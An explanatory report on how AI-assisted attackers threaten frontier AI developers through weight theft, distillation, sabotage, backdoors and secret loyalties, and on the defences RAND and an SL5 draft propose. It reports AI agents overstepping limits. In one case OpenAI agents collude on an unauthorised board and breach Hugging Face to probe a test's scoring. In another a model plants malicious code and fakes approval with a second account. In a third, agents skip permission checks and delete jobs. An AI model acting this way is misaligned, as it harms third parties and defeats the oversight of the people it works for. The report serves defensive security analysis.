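AI models have recently begun to produce another kind of secret. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum encryption standards, which are meant to withstand both ordinary and future quantum computers (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption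 now in use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to change their encryption faster.

On the same day, however, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security researcher, Steve Povolny, who thinks the two statements are about different problems. The joint statement is about whether anyone can break well-made encryption today, while the NSA's own warning is about data that has to stay secret for many years, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

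Gupta goes further in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, saying that the two companies had developed software that could break some encryption standards. The official statements do not support this. The NSA named no companies or algorithms, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that its guidance tells operators to remove some methods but does not describe any of them as broken. Independent cryptographers found that Anthropic's attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. A thief would have gained nothing usable by stealing it, and Anthropic has published the findings.

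A practical attack would be very different. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that any new code-breaking methods the companies discover may be vulnerable to theft. Such a method might fit in a short document, and a thief might be able to use it without the model that found it. It could stay valuable for years, because a US order of June 2026 gives the most important government systems until 2030 or 2031 to change their encryption. Governments would still gain more than minor attackers from reading old messages, since few hackers have a large store of intercepted traffic. But some of the cryptographic methods on the NSA's list also protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies, which criminals could attack without one.

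### Distillation: copying without a break-in

Competitors can also copy some of a model's ability by using it as customers. In distillation, a developer asks one model many questions and trains another on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models against the owners' terms of use, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The companies had allegedly taken billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They bought access through resellers that hid where the requests came from, and shared paid accounts among teams of developers.

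According to the advisory, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 later became the first model intended for open release to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Distillation may therefore have helped shorten the open-weight lag, but the advisory doesn't establish this. It lists mathematics and software engineering among the skills Moonshot copied, but not hacking, and Fable 5 passed risky security questions to a safer model. Some of the hacking ability may still have come with the programming skill.

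The advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek had copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, and neither American model was on sale until the second half of the year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the Chinese engineers more credit and count distillation as one of several innovations behind DeepSeek's results.

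Stolen weights are an exact copy of a model, including abilities that the safeguards hide from ordinary customers, while a distilled model is only an approximation. The developer can also counter distillation while it is happening. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes advice to check customers' identities, look for accounts that run day and night, and quietly send suspected copiers to a weaker model. These measures don't work once the weights are on somebody else's machine.

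Distillation on this scale is out of reach for a minor attacker. Analysts cited in the RAND study put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. But weak attackers can benefit without breaking into anything when a large company does the copying and publishes its model. So even perfect protection of the weights would not keep all of a model's abilities away from them.

### Could one theft lead to another?

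A stolen model might help to steal the next one. The thief would run it without safeguards, use it to break into another developer, take a better model there and start again. For this to continue, four things would have to be true each time:

- The stolen model is clearly better at hacking than anything the thief could already download.
- The thief, or someone who gets the model from them, can afford to run it.
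- A lack of hacking ability was what kept the thief out of the next company. A better model would help less if the obstacle was a disconnected network or a watchful security team.
- Another developer has a still better model that the thief can now reach.

The average number of further thefts that one theft causes is then roughly

a × t × d

where a is the number of attempts per month by everybody who gets the model, t is the number of months before equally good models are freely available, and d is how much the stolen model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose there are 50 attempts a month for six months, and the stolen model raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. Each theft would lead to 50 × 6 × 0.002 = 0.6 more. The whole chain, including the original theft, would average 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + ..., or 2.5 thefts. If there were twice as many attempts, each theft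 would lead to 1.2 more, and the chain would grow until there was nothing left to steal.

That would not take long, because few companies train frontier models. Once a thief has the leading company's model, no other company has a better one to steal, so the thief has to wait for the next generation. The speed of the process would therefore depend on how fast developers improve their models as well as on how fast attackers work. The formula also overestimates the length of the chain because it treats attempts as independent. The original victim still has its model and can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses.

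A few thefts close together seem more likely than an endless chain. The fourth condition is the hardest to judge from outside, although according to a report in Daily Sabah, OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's security level 3.

Other stolen material could help the next attack sooner. A thief can use a password for a shared supplier or a list of unrepaired flaws the same day, without expensive chips.

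### Sabotage

Some kinds of sabotage are easier than theft for a minor attacker, because a saboteur doesn't have to take terabytes of data out of the building, sell anything or pay for chips. Other kinds need knowledge or physical access that AI can't easily supply.

| Sabotage | Access needed | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting training data from public sources | None inside the company | Placing material where the developer will collect it |
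| Adding hidden behaviour in later training | Network access to the training systems, or help from an insider | Inside knowledge of how the company trains and tests its models |
| Deleting models, code or results | Network access with permission to delete | Reaching the backups as well |
| Disabling a data centre through its control systems | Network access to those systems | Knowledge of industrial equipment |
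| Damaging buildings, chips or power supplies directly | Physical access | People on the spot who will risk arrest |

Hidden behaviour planted in a model could do the most harm for the least visible effort. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describes two forms. A basic backdoor, which is already technically possible, makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular phrase, for instance by writing insecure code. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. According to the report, current models aren't capable enough for this but may be soon.

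*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, seems to disagree. It says people can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that tests of their outputs fail to detect. But it counts any model that secretly favours somebody's interests as having a secret loyalty, while the stronger form in *AI Integrity* requires a model that schemes on its own. Altering an open-weight model on one's own computer is also much easier than secretly making the same change in another company's training process.

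Without breaking in, an outsider can influence that process only by corrupting material that the developer collects from public sources. According to *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, this would probably produce only basic backdoors, because the attacker can see so little of the training. A minor attacker could also alter an open-weight model and publish it as a harmless improvement. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner that would find such models.

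A backdoor in a widely used coding model could give a weak attacker access to many companies. Nevo noted in 2025 that Google and Microsoft said AI wrote as much as 30 percent of their code. If such a model inserted the same flaw into its customers' programs, the attacker would know what to look for in thousands of systems. The AI developer would suffer only part of the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a backdoor for use in a war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

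Deletion takes much less skill. The agents in Sela's retail campaign destroyed some victims' data as a side effect of cleaning up. A developer could lose months of training if it has no recent copy that the attacker can't reach. A criminal could also demand money to restore the files, so deletion can pay even when the attacker has no use for the model.

Shutting down a data centre could be just as expensive. If a centre cost $10 billion and its equipment stays useful for five years, each idle day costs the owner about $5.5 million. The attacker might be able to shut it down over the network by interfering with power or cooling. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, suggests that AI can supply some of the knowledge needed, but it is weak evidence about whether an outsider could reach the controls of a real data centre. Causing physical damage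 remains hard for an amateur or a lone professional, even with AI.

Few cases of successful sabotage are publicly known. Banerjee, who writes about AI integrity, warns that the most successful operations may never become public, since neither the victim nor the attacker has a reason to publicise them. This is a serious problem for judging what states have done, but it matters less for minor attackers who delete files or shut down equipment, because the owner would notice at once. A beginner who planted a crude backdoor might go unnoticed for longer, but would have little way of knowing whether it had survived the rest of training.

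## How exposed are AI developers to attackers who have AI help?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below security level 3 (SL3), which RAND designed to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. If the rating is right, a lone hacker should normally fail to breach either company, unless AI makes that hacker about as capable as a syndicate.

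The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta. The companies' replies, as reported by Protothema, did not dispute the rating. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

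Anthropic had already said something similar about itself in its August risk report. According to a security blogger's account, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protection of model weights to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop those attackers. Its design offers slightly less protection than SL3, because RAND's class of insiders includes senior researchers, so it fits a rating of "at or just below" SL3.

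A company's security may not stop all the attacks it is designed to stop. Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave its network, two-person approval for access to model weights, and hardware security keys. But it blacked out its caveats on six of them without revealing which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

Security can also be uneven within one company. Some months before the Financial Times report, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article by attacksurfaceai, rated frontier developers at roughly SL3. It also notes that Anthropic already had at least one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run. A developer could have that measure and still be vulnerable to a disgruntled employee.

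Other developers have published less. OpenAI's rules require extra security for a model that reaches its "Critical" level, even if the company never releases it, but attacksurfaceai found the details vague or missing. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, which Nevo criticised, set a target below SL3 for some dangerous models. In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

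### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors (ways of getting closer to a developer's weights) in nine categories. RAND treats a vector as feasible for a class of attacker if a single operation has more than a 20 percent chance of success. The table counts the feasible vectors for each class. The last column is this report's judgement, not RAND's, and is based on the evidence in earlier sections.

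| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | Does AI remove the main cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Largely |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Largely |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Partly |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Largely |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Partly |
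| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Hardly |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Hardly |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Partly |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | Hardly |
| **All** | **38** | **10** | **15** | **29** | **37** | |

These counts overstate the danger to a developer at SL3, because RAND assumed a victim with only basic security and counted an attack as a success even if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights. But RAND's experts agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about states, so the columns that matter most here are more reliable.

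**Running unauthorised code** takes mostly skill and time, and models now supply much of both. According to attacksurfaceai, the time from discovering a flaw to confirming an exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A large stock of zero-days is harder to get because attackers have to keep replacing the ones that defenders fix. RAND lists such a stock as a separate attack vector and gives even OC3 only a 20 to 40 percent chance of using one.

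**Compromising credentials** was feasible for amateurs before AI agents existed. A model can write the phishing message, sort through exposed passwords and, once the attacker is inside, look for ways to gain more permissions. Hardware keys make a stolen password much less useful by itself, so an attacker would gain less from this kind of attack on a frontier developer than on an ordinary company.

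**Bypassing the security system** means finding a wrong setting, a forgotten copy of the data or a less secure way to log in. RAND's scores for wrong settings rise only from 2 for an amateur to 3 for the strongest state. That makes sense, because even a state can't exploit a mistake that nobody made. If the mistake exists, finding it mostly takes patient searching, which the agents that Fagerland watched did. An amateur with a good agent might come close to a state's chance of success.

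**Undermining the access control system** requires a flaw in the encryption or login software itself, or a backdoor. AI can help look for flaws, but planting a backdoor in a widely used product usually takes influence over the people who make it, which a model can't provide.

**AI-specific attacks** include exploiting flaws in machine learning software, using a prompt to make a model run harmful code, and working out a model's weights from its answers. RAND considered the last of these infeasible even for OC3. AI should help attackers exploit the software flaws, as it does with flaws in other software. Distillation would still take money and many accounts. RAND expected that all five vectors in this category could change very rapidly, and most of its experts agreed that they were highly uncertain.

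**Supply chain attacks** reach a developer through its suppliers or through code it takes from others. A July 2026 test by AISI suggests how AI could help. AISI ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and their normal safeguards off. According to ai.rud.is, the models took action against real targets in ten of the runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source program and used a second account to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change. Such an attack takes patience and false identities, and the model managed both without help, although it had picked the wrong program.

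AI helps least in the three remaining categories. Wiretaps and physical entry require somebody on site. The equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 cable that gives full remote control of a device, but somebody still has to plug it in. Tampering with secure hardware requires a laboratory and physical access to the machine. Bribery and extortion require money or leverage over somebody.

Insiders already have the access that AI can't provide, and an AI agent could supply the expertise they often lack. A disgruntled employee who knows where the model weights are but not how to copy them unnoticed might gain more from AI than any outsider. Anthropic's protection is narrower than SL3 here because it doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, and AI could make an ordinary insider more sophisticated.

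### If AI moved attackers up a class

Suppose 40 OC2 operations and 4 OC3 operations target a developer at SL3 each year. An operation has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights if it performs like OC2, 1 percent if it performs like OC3 and 20 percent if it performs like OC4. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out attacks by states and treats the operations as independent.

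| | Expected thefts per year | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI help | 0.08 | 8% |
| OC2 operations perform like OC3 | 0.44 | 36% |
| OC3 operations also perform like OC4 | 1.2 | 73% |

The first shift raises the risk by increasing the number of operations that SL3 is supposed to stop from 4 a year to 44. None of the attackers is stronger than SL3 was designed for, but a defence that stops 99 percent of these operations will sometimes fail. The second shift makes four operations a year stronger than SL3 was designed for, and those four account for two-thirds of the expected thefts.

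If a developer were just below SL3, and an OC3-like operation succeeded against it 3 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 74 percent after the first shift alone. A developer at full SL3 would face about the same chance after both shifts. The qualifier "or just below" in the Financial Times report could therefore make a large difference to the estimated risk.

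No study has measured whether AI moves attackers up a whole RAND class, from OC2 to OC3 or from OC3 to OC4. RAND's trial and retest measured performance on exercises, and the criminal cases have no control group. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) tries to estimate how much AI added in real cases of misuse. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. Even if that is right, it would not establish a shift of a whole class, because RAND's classes also depend on money, infrastructure and access.

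RAND's list gives a rough idea of how far AI could take an attacker. Fourteen vectors become feasible between OC2 and OC3. Seven of these mostly need presence, equipment, money or an existing relationship:

- two kinds of physical access
- access to disconnected networks
- wiretaps
- bribes
- extortion
- access that the organisation itself has approved

The other seven are closer to work a person can do at a keyboard, such as finding flaws in login software. AI could also improve an OC2 attacker's chances with vectors that were already feasible, such as finding and exploiting a zero-day. A lone hacker with very good AI help might therefore perform like an OC3 attacker over the network while remaining at OC2 in everything else.

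The second shift looks much less likely as a whole. Eight more vectors become feasible between OC3 and OC4, and only one of them, working out a model's weights from its answers, is mainly computer work. The others include armed break-ins and getting a spy hired. AI could still bring a syndicate closer to a state in digital attacks, where the state's larger stock of zero-days is one of the biggest differences between the two classes. That may be enough to reach weights that a developer keeps on a network.

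### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim was apparently to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

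The breach is good evidence that agents can get into a technology company that other AI companies depend on, without a person choosing the target. It is much weaker evidence of what an attacker with little money could do, because OpenAI provided the models and computing power. If each of the 700 agents had cost $168, the typical price of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range, the total would have been about $118,000, nearly twelve times the budget of an OC2 operation. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different and the attack might have worked with far fewer agents, though nobody has shown that it would have.

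Attackers' access to some of Hugging Face's systems is also weak evidence about whether they could reach a frontier developer's closed weights. Hugging Face mainly shares models that anyone may download, while a frontier developer keeps its best weights from everyone outside the company and most people inside it.

Claude models have also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents, in which models without safeguards against hacking had internet access because another company's test environment was misconfigured. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's review of the August report, models had this access by mistake on 141,006 occasions, and nobody noticed until the events at OpenAI prompted a review. The very low rate of three incidents in 141,006 occasions does not measure how often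 an attack would succeed, because the models were presumably told to attack the test targets, not outside companies.

### Lapses at developers and suppliers

AI developers have also made mistakes that an attacker could have used. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's website software revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company announced it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. According to attacksurfaceai, both leaks were caused by company errors, not break-ins. Someone with no hacking skill could have read the material once it was public.

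The clearest case of unauthorised access by people with few resources came in April. Several contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and ended it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not reach any model weights, customer data or core networks.

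These contractors probably had little money or infrastructure, but they already had access to a supplier's system, so they were more like the insiders RAND describes than a distant amateur. There is no public sign that AI helped them. The case shows that someone can use a restricted model without stealing it, and that a supplier can be the easier way in. Distillation would have been a more worrying use of their access, and thezvi considers it the greatest concern.

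The article's title refers to another lapse at the same suppliers, in which about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models over eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. The lapse was the sort of configuration error on RAND's list, not a theft, and it lasted far longer than an attacker would need to find it.

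In an incident inside Anthropic that is more relevant to sabotage, an employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring records to confirm it. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. An outsider who had taken control of such an agent would have had enough access to cause serious damage without breaking into the cluster separately.

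Monitoring might also miss an intruder who used the company's agents more carefully. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its models and found several new ones, some of which the company has fixed. The system checked only 0.2 percent of the exchanges in one large category of internal traffic.

Anthropic appears in most of these examples partly because it publishes more about its mistakes than other developers do. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The hacker's resources are not publicly known, and the AI agents that now help attackers did not exist yet. None of these lapses is a confirmed example of a poorly resourced outsider using AI to break into a frontier developer.

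### No known theft by a hacker

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into an AI developer and stealing a frontier model's weights. RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks by 2024, involving a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, but neither is known to have resulted from a break-in.

The lack of a publicly known theft is more reassuring if thefts usually become public. Suppose, for illustration, that five leading developers each have a 20 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in any year. If only 5 percent of thefts become known, there is an 86 percent chance of hearing about none in three years (0.99¹⁵). If 80 percent become known, the chance is only 7 percent (0.84¹⁵). Real attackers also differ in how often their thefts become known. RAND's experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had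 never become public. A minor attacker is more likely to make mistakes, demand a ransom or publish the model, any of which could reveal the theft. The lack of a known case is therefore better evidence that weak attackers haven't stolen weights than that states haven't.

This evidence is also mostly about the past. Open-weight models that roughly match Mythos Preview at building exploits have existed only since August 2026, and tools like Cairn and ARTEX spread widely only in the second half of the year. A careful theft in November might not have been discovered by December. Anthropic also expects stealing model weights to become more attractive as checks on customers and defences against distillation improve. It expects its systems to become harder to defend as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

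## What protection would be enough?

A better AI model helps an attacker much more against some defences than others. It makes obscure mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't increase how much data a low-bandwidth connection can carry. A developer that expects stronger attackers should therefore rely more on such limits, as long as nobody can find a way around them.

In its study of model weights, RAND (2024) asked developers to start with seven measures: keep fewer copies, give fewer people access, harden the software that touches the weights, hire outside testers, build overlapping defences, watch for insider threats, and encrypt the weights even while in use. None was in wide use at the time, but RAND thought developers could adopt all seven within a year.

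### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every extra copy of the weights gives an attacker another place to look, often a less secure one. Keeping copies in a few central places mainly protects against outsiders who search for forgotten servers, which AI agents do well. Other security measures also depend on limiting where copies are kept, because a company can't control access to copies it doesn't know about.

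RAND suggests that at SL3, no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, no more than 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to copy them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over each person's account in a year, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least one account is 63 percent with 100 accounts and 18 percent with 20. If two of those 20 people must approve any copying, the attacker needs two accounts, and the chance drops to 1.7 percent. Real accounts aren't independent, since one attack may take several, but two-person approval clearly adds a lot of protection. It works against both hackers who steal an account and employees who misuse their own.

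The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how tightly to limit access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

An insider-threat programme looks for employees who may be planning a theft or are under pressure from someone else. AI gives developers more reason to have one, because it makes insiders more capable. Outside testing helps against every class of attacker, but only if the company fixes the problems the testers find. For SL3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, so that the testing also covers what an insider could do.

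### How long would it take to copy a model?

Most employees who use a model's weights don't need to read them. A narrow interface lets them run or train the model without giving them the weights file. Designing one is harder than it sounds, because even if a function returns only a single weight, somebody could copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

RAND also suggests letting researchers run any code on a server that can send out very little data. Its example limits are 400 kilobytes an hour per server and 1 gigabyte a month per researcher. The table applies these limits to the theft of a 1-terabyte model, both for a thief who needs all of it and for one who needs only a tenth.

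| Outgoing connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second, no other limit | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 50 researchers' accounts, 1 gigabyte a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| One researcher's account, 1 gigabyte a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour for the whole server | 285 years | 29 years |

The right-hand column matters because a thief may not need an exact copy. If a model stores each weight in 16 bits, a version with 4 bits per weight is a quarter of the size and often works well. A thief may also need only a quarter of the weights to get dangerous abilities from a model made up of many specialised parts. Together, these reductions would shrink 1 terabyte to about 63 gigabytes. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the file's size. *Aggressive Compression Enables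 LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

The table also shows that a limit for each person isn't enough. RAND gives fifty as an example of a maximum number of accounts, and an attacker who controlled all fifty could take the smaller version in two months. A limit on the whole server would prevent this. The server also has to enforce the limit in a way an intruder can't switch off, which is why RAND moves enforcement into hardware at SL4.

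A model that serves the public is harder to protect this way. If it sends customers 10 million answers a day of 2 kilobytes each (again, invented figures), the company has to let out 20 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use that whole allowance would have the smaller version in five days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests letting a message leave only if it matches a request that came in, and also checking the traffic and customers' identities. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and not very disruptive, while others said they didn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. They may have had different systems in mind, since a research server can manage with far less output than a public service.

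Limits on copying a model's weights do not prevent distillation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that attackers can also work out approximate weights or details of a model's design by querying it over time. It recommends restricting the number of queries if these methods prove practical.

### Encryption, isolation and suppliers

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't simply read them. This helps against hackers and staff at a rented data centre, but much less against someone with permission to run the model, who can still use it. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a good next step, although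 it was not yet ready for everyday use.

An isolated network has no connection to the outside world, so a remote hacker cannot attack it directly, however good their AI model is. They would need help from an insider, physical access, or a way to hide something in material the company brings in. Isolation is therefore one of the strongest defences against the attackers this report is mainly about, though it is also one of the most inconvenient.

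The company still has to bring software, chips and training data into an isolated network, so it needs supply-chain checks, including keeping a list of every component, reviewing suppliers and inspecting equipment for tampering. Code needs particular care because a company that checks only whether a fix works could accept one with malicious code hidden inside, as in AISI's July test. Reviewers have to read the whole change, and the company has to know who those reviewers are.

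### From SL3 to SL5

The three upper levels build on each other, and they differ most in how much the defender is willing to trust.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | A few central places, on dedicated machines | Isolated, with hardware limits on output | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use |
| Trust in technology | Simple, carefully reviewed software may guard the weights | Software alone can't guard the most critical points | Key hardware needs formal mathematical checks |
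| Staff | Insider-threat programme | Stricter programme with occasional integrity tests | Supervision for everybody with physical access |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Priorities | Fewer ways in | Preventing leaks comes before other company goals | Security comes well before keeping systems running |

If each layer independently stopped 90 percent of attacks, 1 percent would get through two layers and 0.01 percent through four. Layers that share a supplier, an administrator or a mistake aren't independent, so adding more of them can help much less.

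According to RAND, nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND's experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

RAND advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next. But it advises companies that need several levels within a few years to start early on anything that takes a long time to build.

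### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is working on those slow parts. Its members include security staff from AI developers, chip makers and data-centre companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not mean that either endorses the draft.

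The draft covers only requirements that companies must plan for years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most everyday security to existing US government standards. In one respect it is broader than RAND's study, which dealt only with theft of weights, because it also covers research secrets, sabotage and hidden changes to models.

Its central requirement is a network for training and internal use with no outside connections. Inside that network are "Weight Enclaves", even more isolated areas that hold the weights:

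- Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- A physical limit caps how much data can leave. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted storage devices.
- The buildings follow rules for US rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless equipment, and at least two authorised people have to be present.
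- The AI chips decrypt data only internally, encrypt what they send each other and refuse unsigned code.
- Five levels of vetting apply to staff. People at the lowest level go through screening again every 18 months, and those at the highest every 13.
- Two encryption devices from different manufacturers protect each connection between sites, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose everything.
- All incoming data waits in a separate area for checks, because text or code could contain an attack on the models.

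Some of the necessary protection isn't possible yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the computer's main processor, and that commercial chip makers don't try to stop physical attacks. Even if every operation on a chip is safe by itself, an attacker may be able to combine several to get data out. Chips take years to design, so AI developers have to ask for better protection long before they need it.

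The draft leaves several large problems unsolved. It sets no limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. Nobody knows how to detect malicious training data reliably. A private company may not be able to vet people well enough to guard against foreign intelligence services, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor them. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open whether such a certificate is worth much.

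The largest practical question is whether long-distance connections can ever be safe enough. If they can't, developers may be unable to train one model in several data centres at once, or may have to move updates between sites on storage devices, perhaps once a day. The public also can't reach anything on the network, so a company couldn't sell access to a model directly from it. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less once a model is worth more for doing AI research inside the company than for serving customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, unless something changes, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research, which would be too late for its main purpose.

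### Nevo's national programme

Nevo wants the US government to develop what companies can't build alone. The White House would coordinate work in five areas over two to three years. He calls the goal optionality, meaning the country would have the tools for SL5 ready without having to use them all immediately.

The NSA and CISA would help software developers check their code and everything it depends on. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to replace insecure code automatically and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended.

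**Hardware.** The government would share its anti-tampering technology, pay for safer AI chips and trace where components come from. It might also keep a reserve of critical components, as it does with oil.

**Personnel.** Agencies would help companies screen staff in sensitive jobs and advise them on controlling access. The screening may require changes to employment law. Anyone who could undermine security alone might get personal protection.

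**Facilities.** Small pilot centres would run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a model that turned out to be dangerous after training would also be moved there. Full-scale centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with companies.

**Security operations.** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days and physical break-ins. Intelligence agencies would share what they know about threats, and key employees would get security clearances faster so they could receive it.

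Much of the software work would also help against weak attackers, because they exploit the same flaws as stronger ones. Most of the hardware and facilities work is meant to defend against states. The pilot centres seem the best value, since they would show how much SL5 slows people down before anyone spends tens of billions on it.

### Which attacker should a developer design for?

The threat from weak attackers with AI could be a reason to concentrate on good basic security. Most of the break-ins described earlier exploited familiar kinds of flaws, and ARTEX could fail completely where victims had basic protections. Basic security is also cheaper and quicker to install than a new data centre. Even the experts who disagreed about SL5 agreed that the basics were essential.

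This argument is convincing for most companies. How far it applies to an AI developer depends on what counts as basic. RAND's SL2 leaves out insiders, and its example deadline for installing security updates on a company's main systems is 21 days. That is too slow against attackers who can build a working attack in hours, as in the PaperCut case. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded against the automated protection of AISI's Zero Energy network, although no security team was watching it. This suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on software alone to guard its weights.

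"Most threats" is also a poor standard for an asset that somebody needs to steal only once. If a company stops 999 attempts and the thousandth attacker publishes the weights, the company can't get them back.

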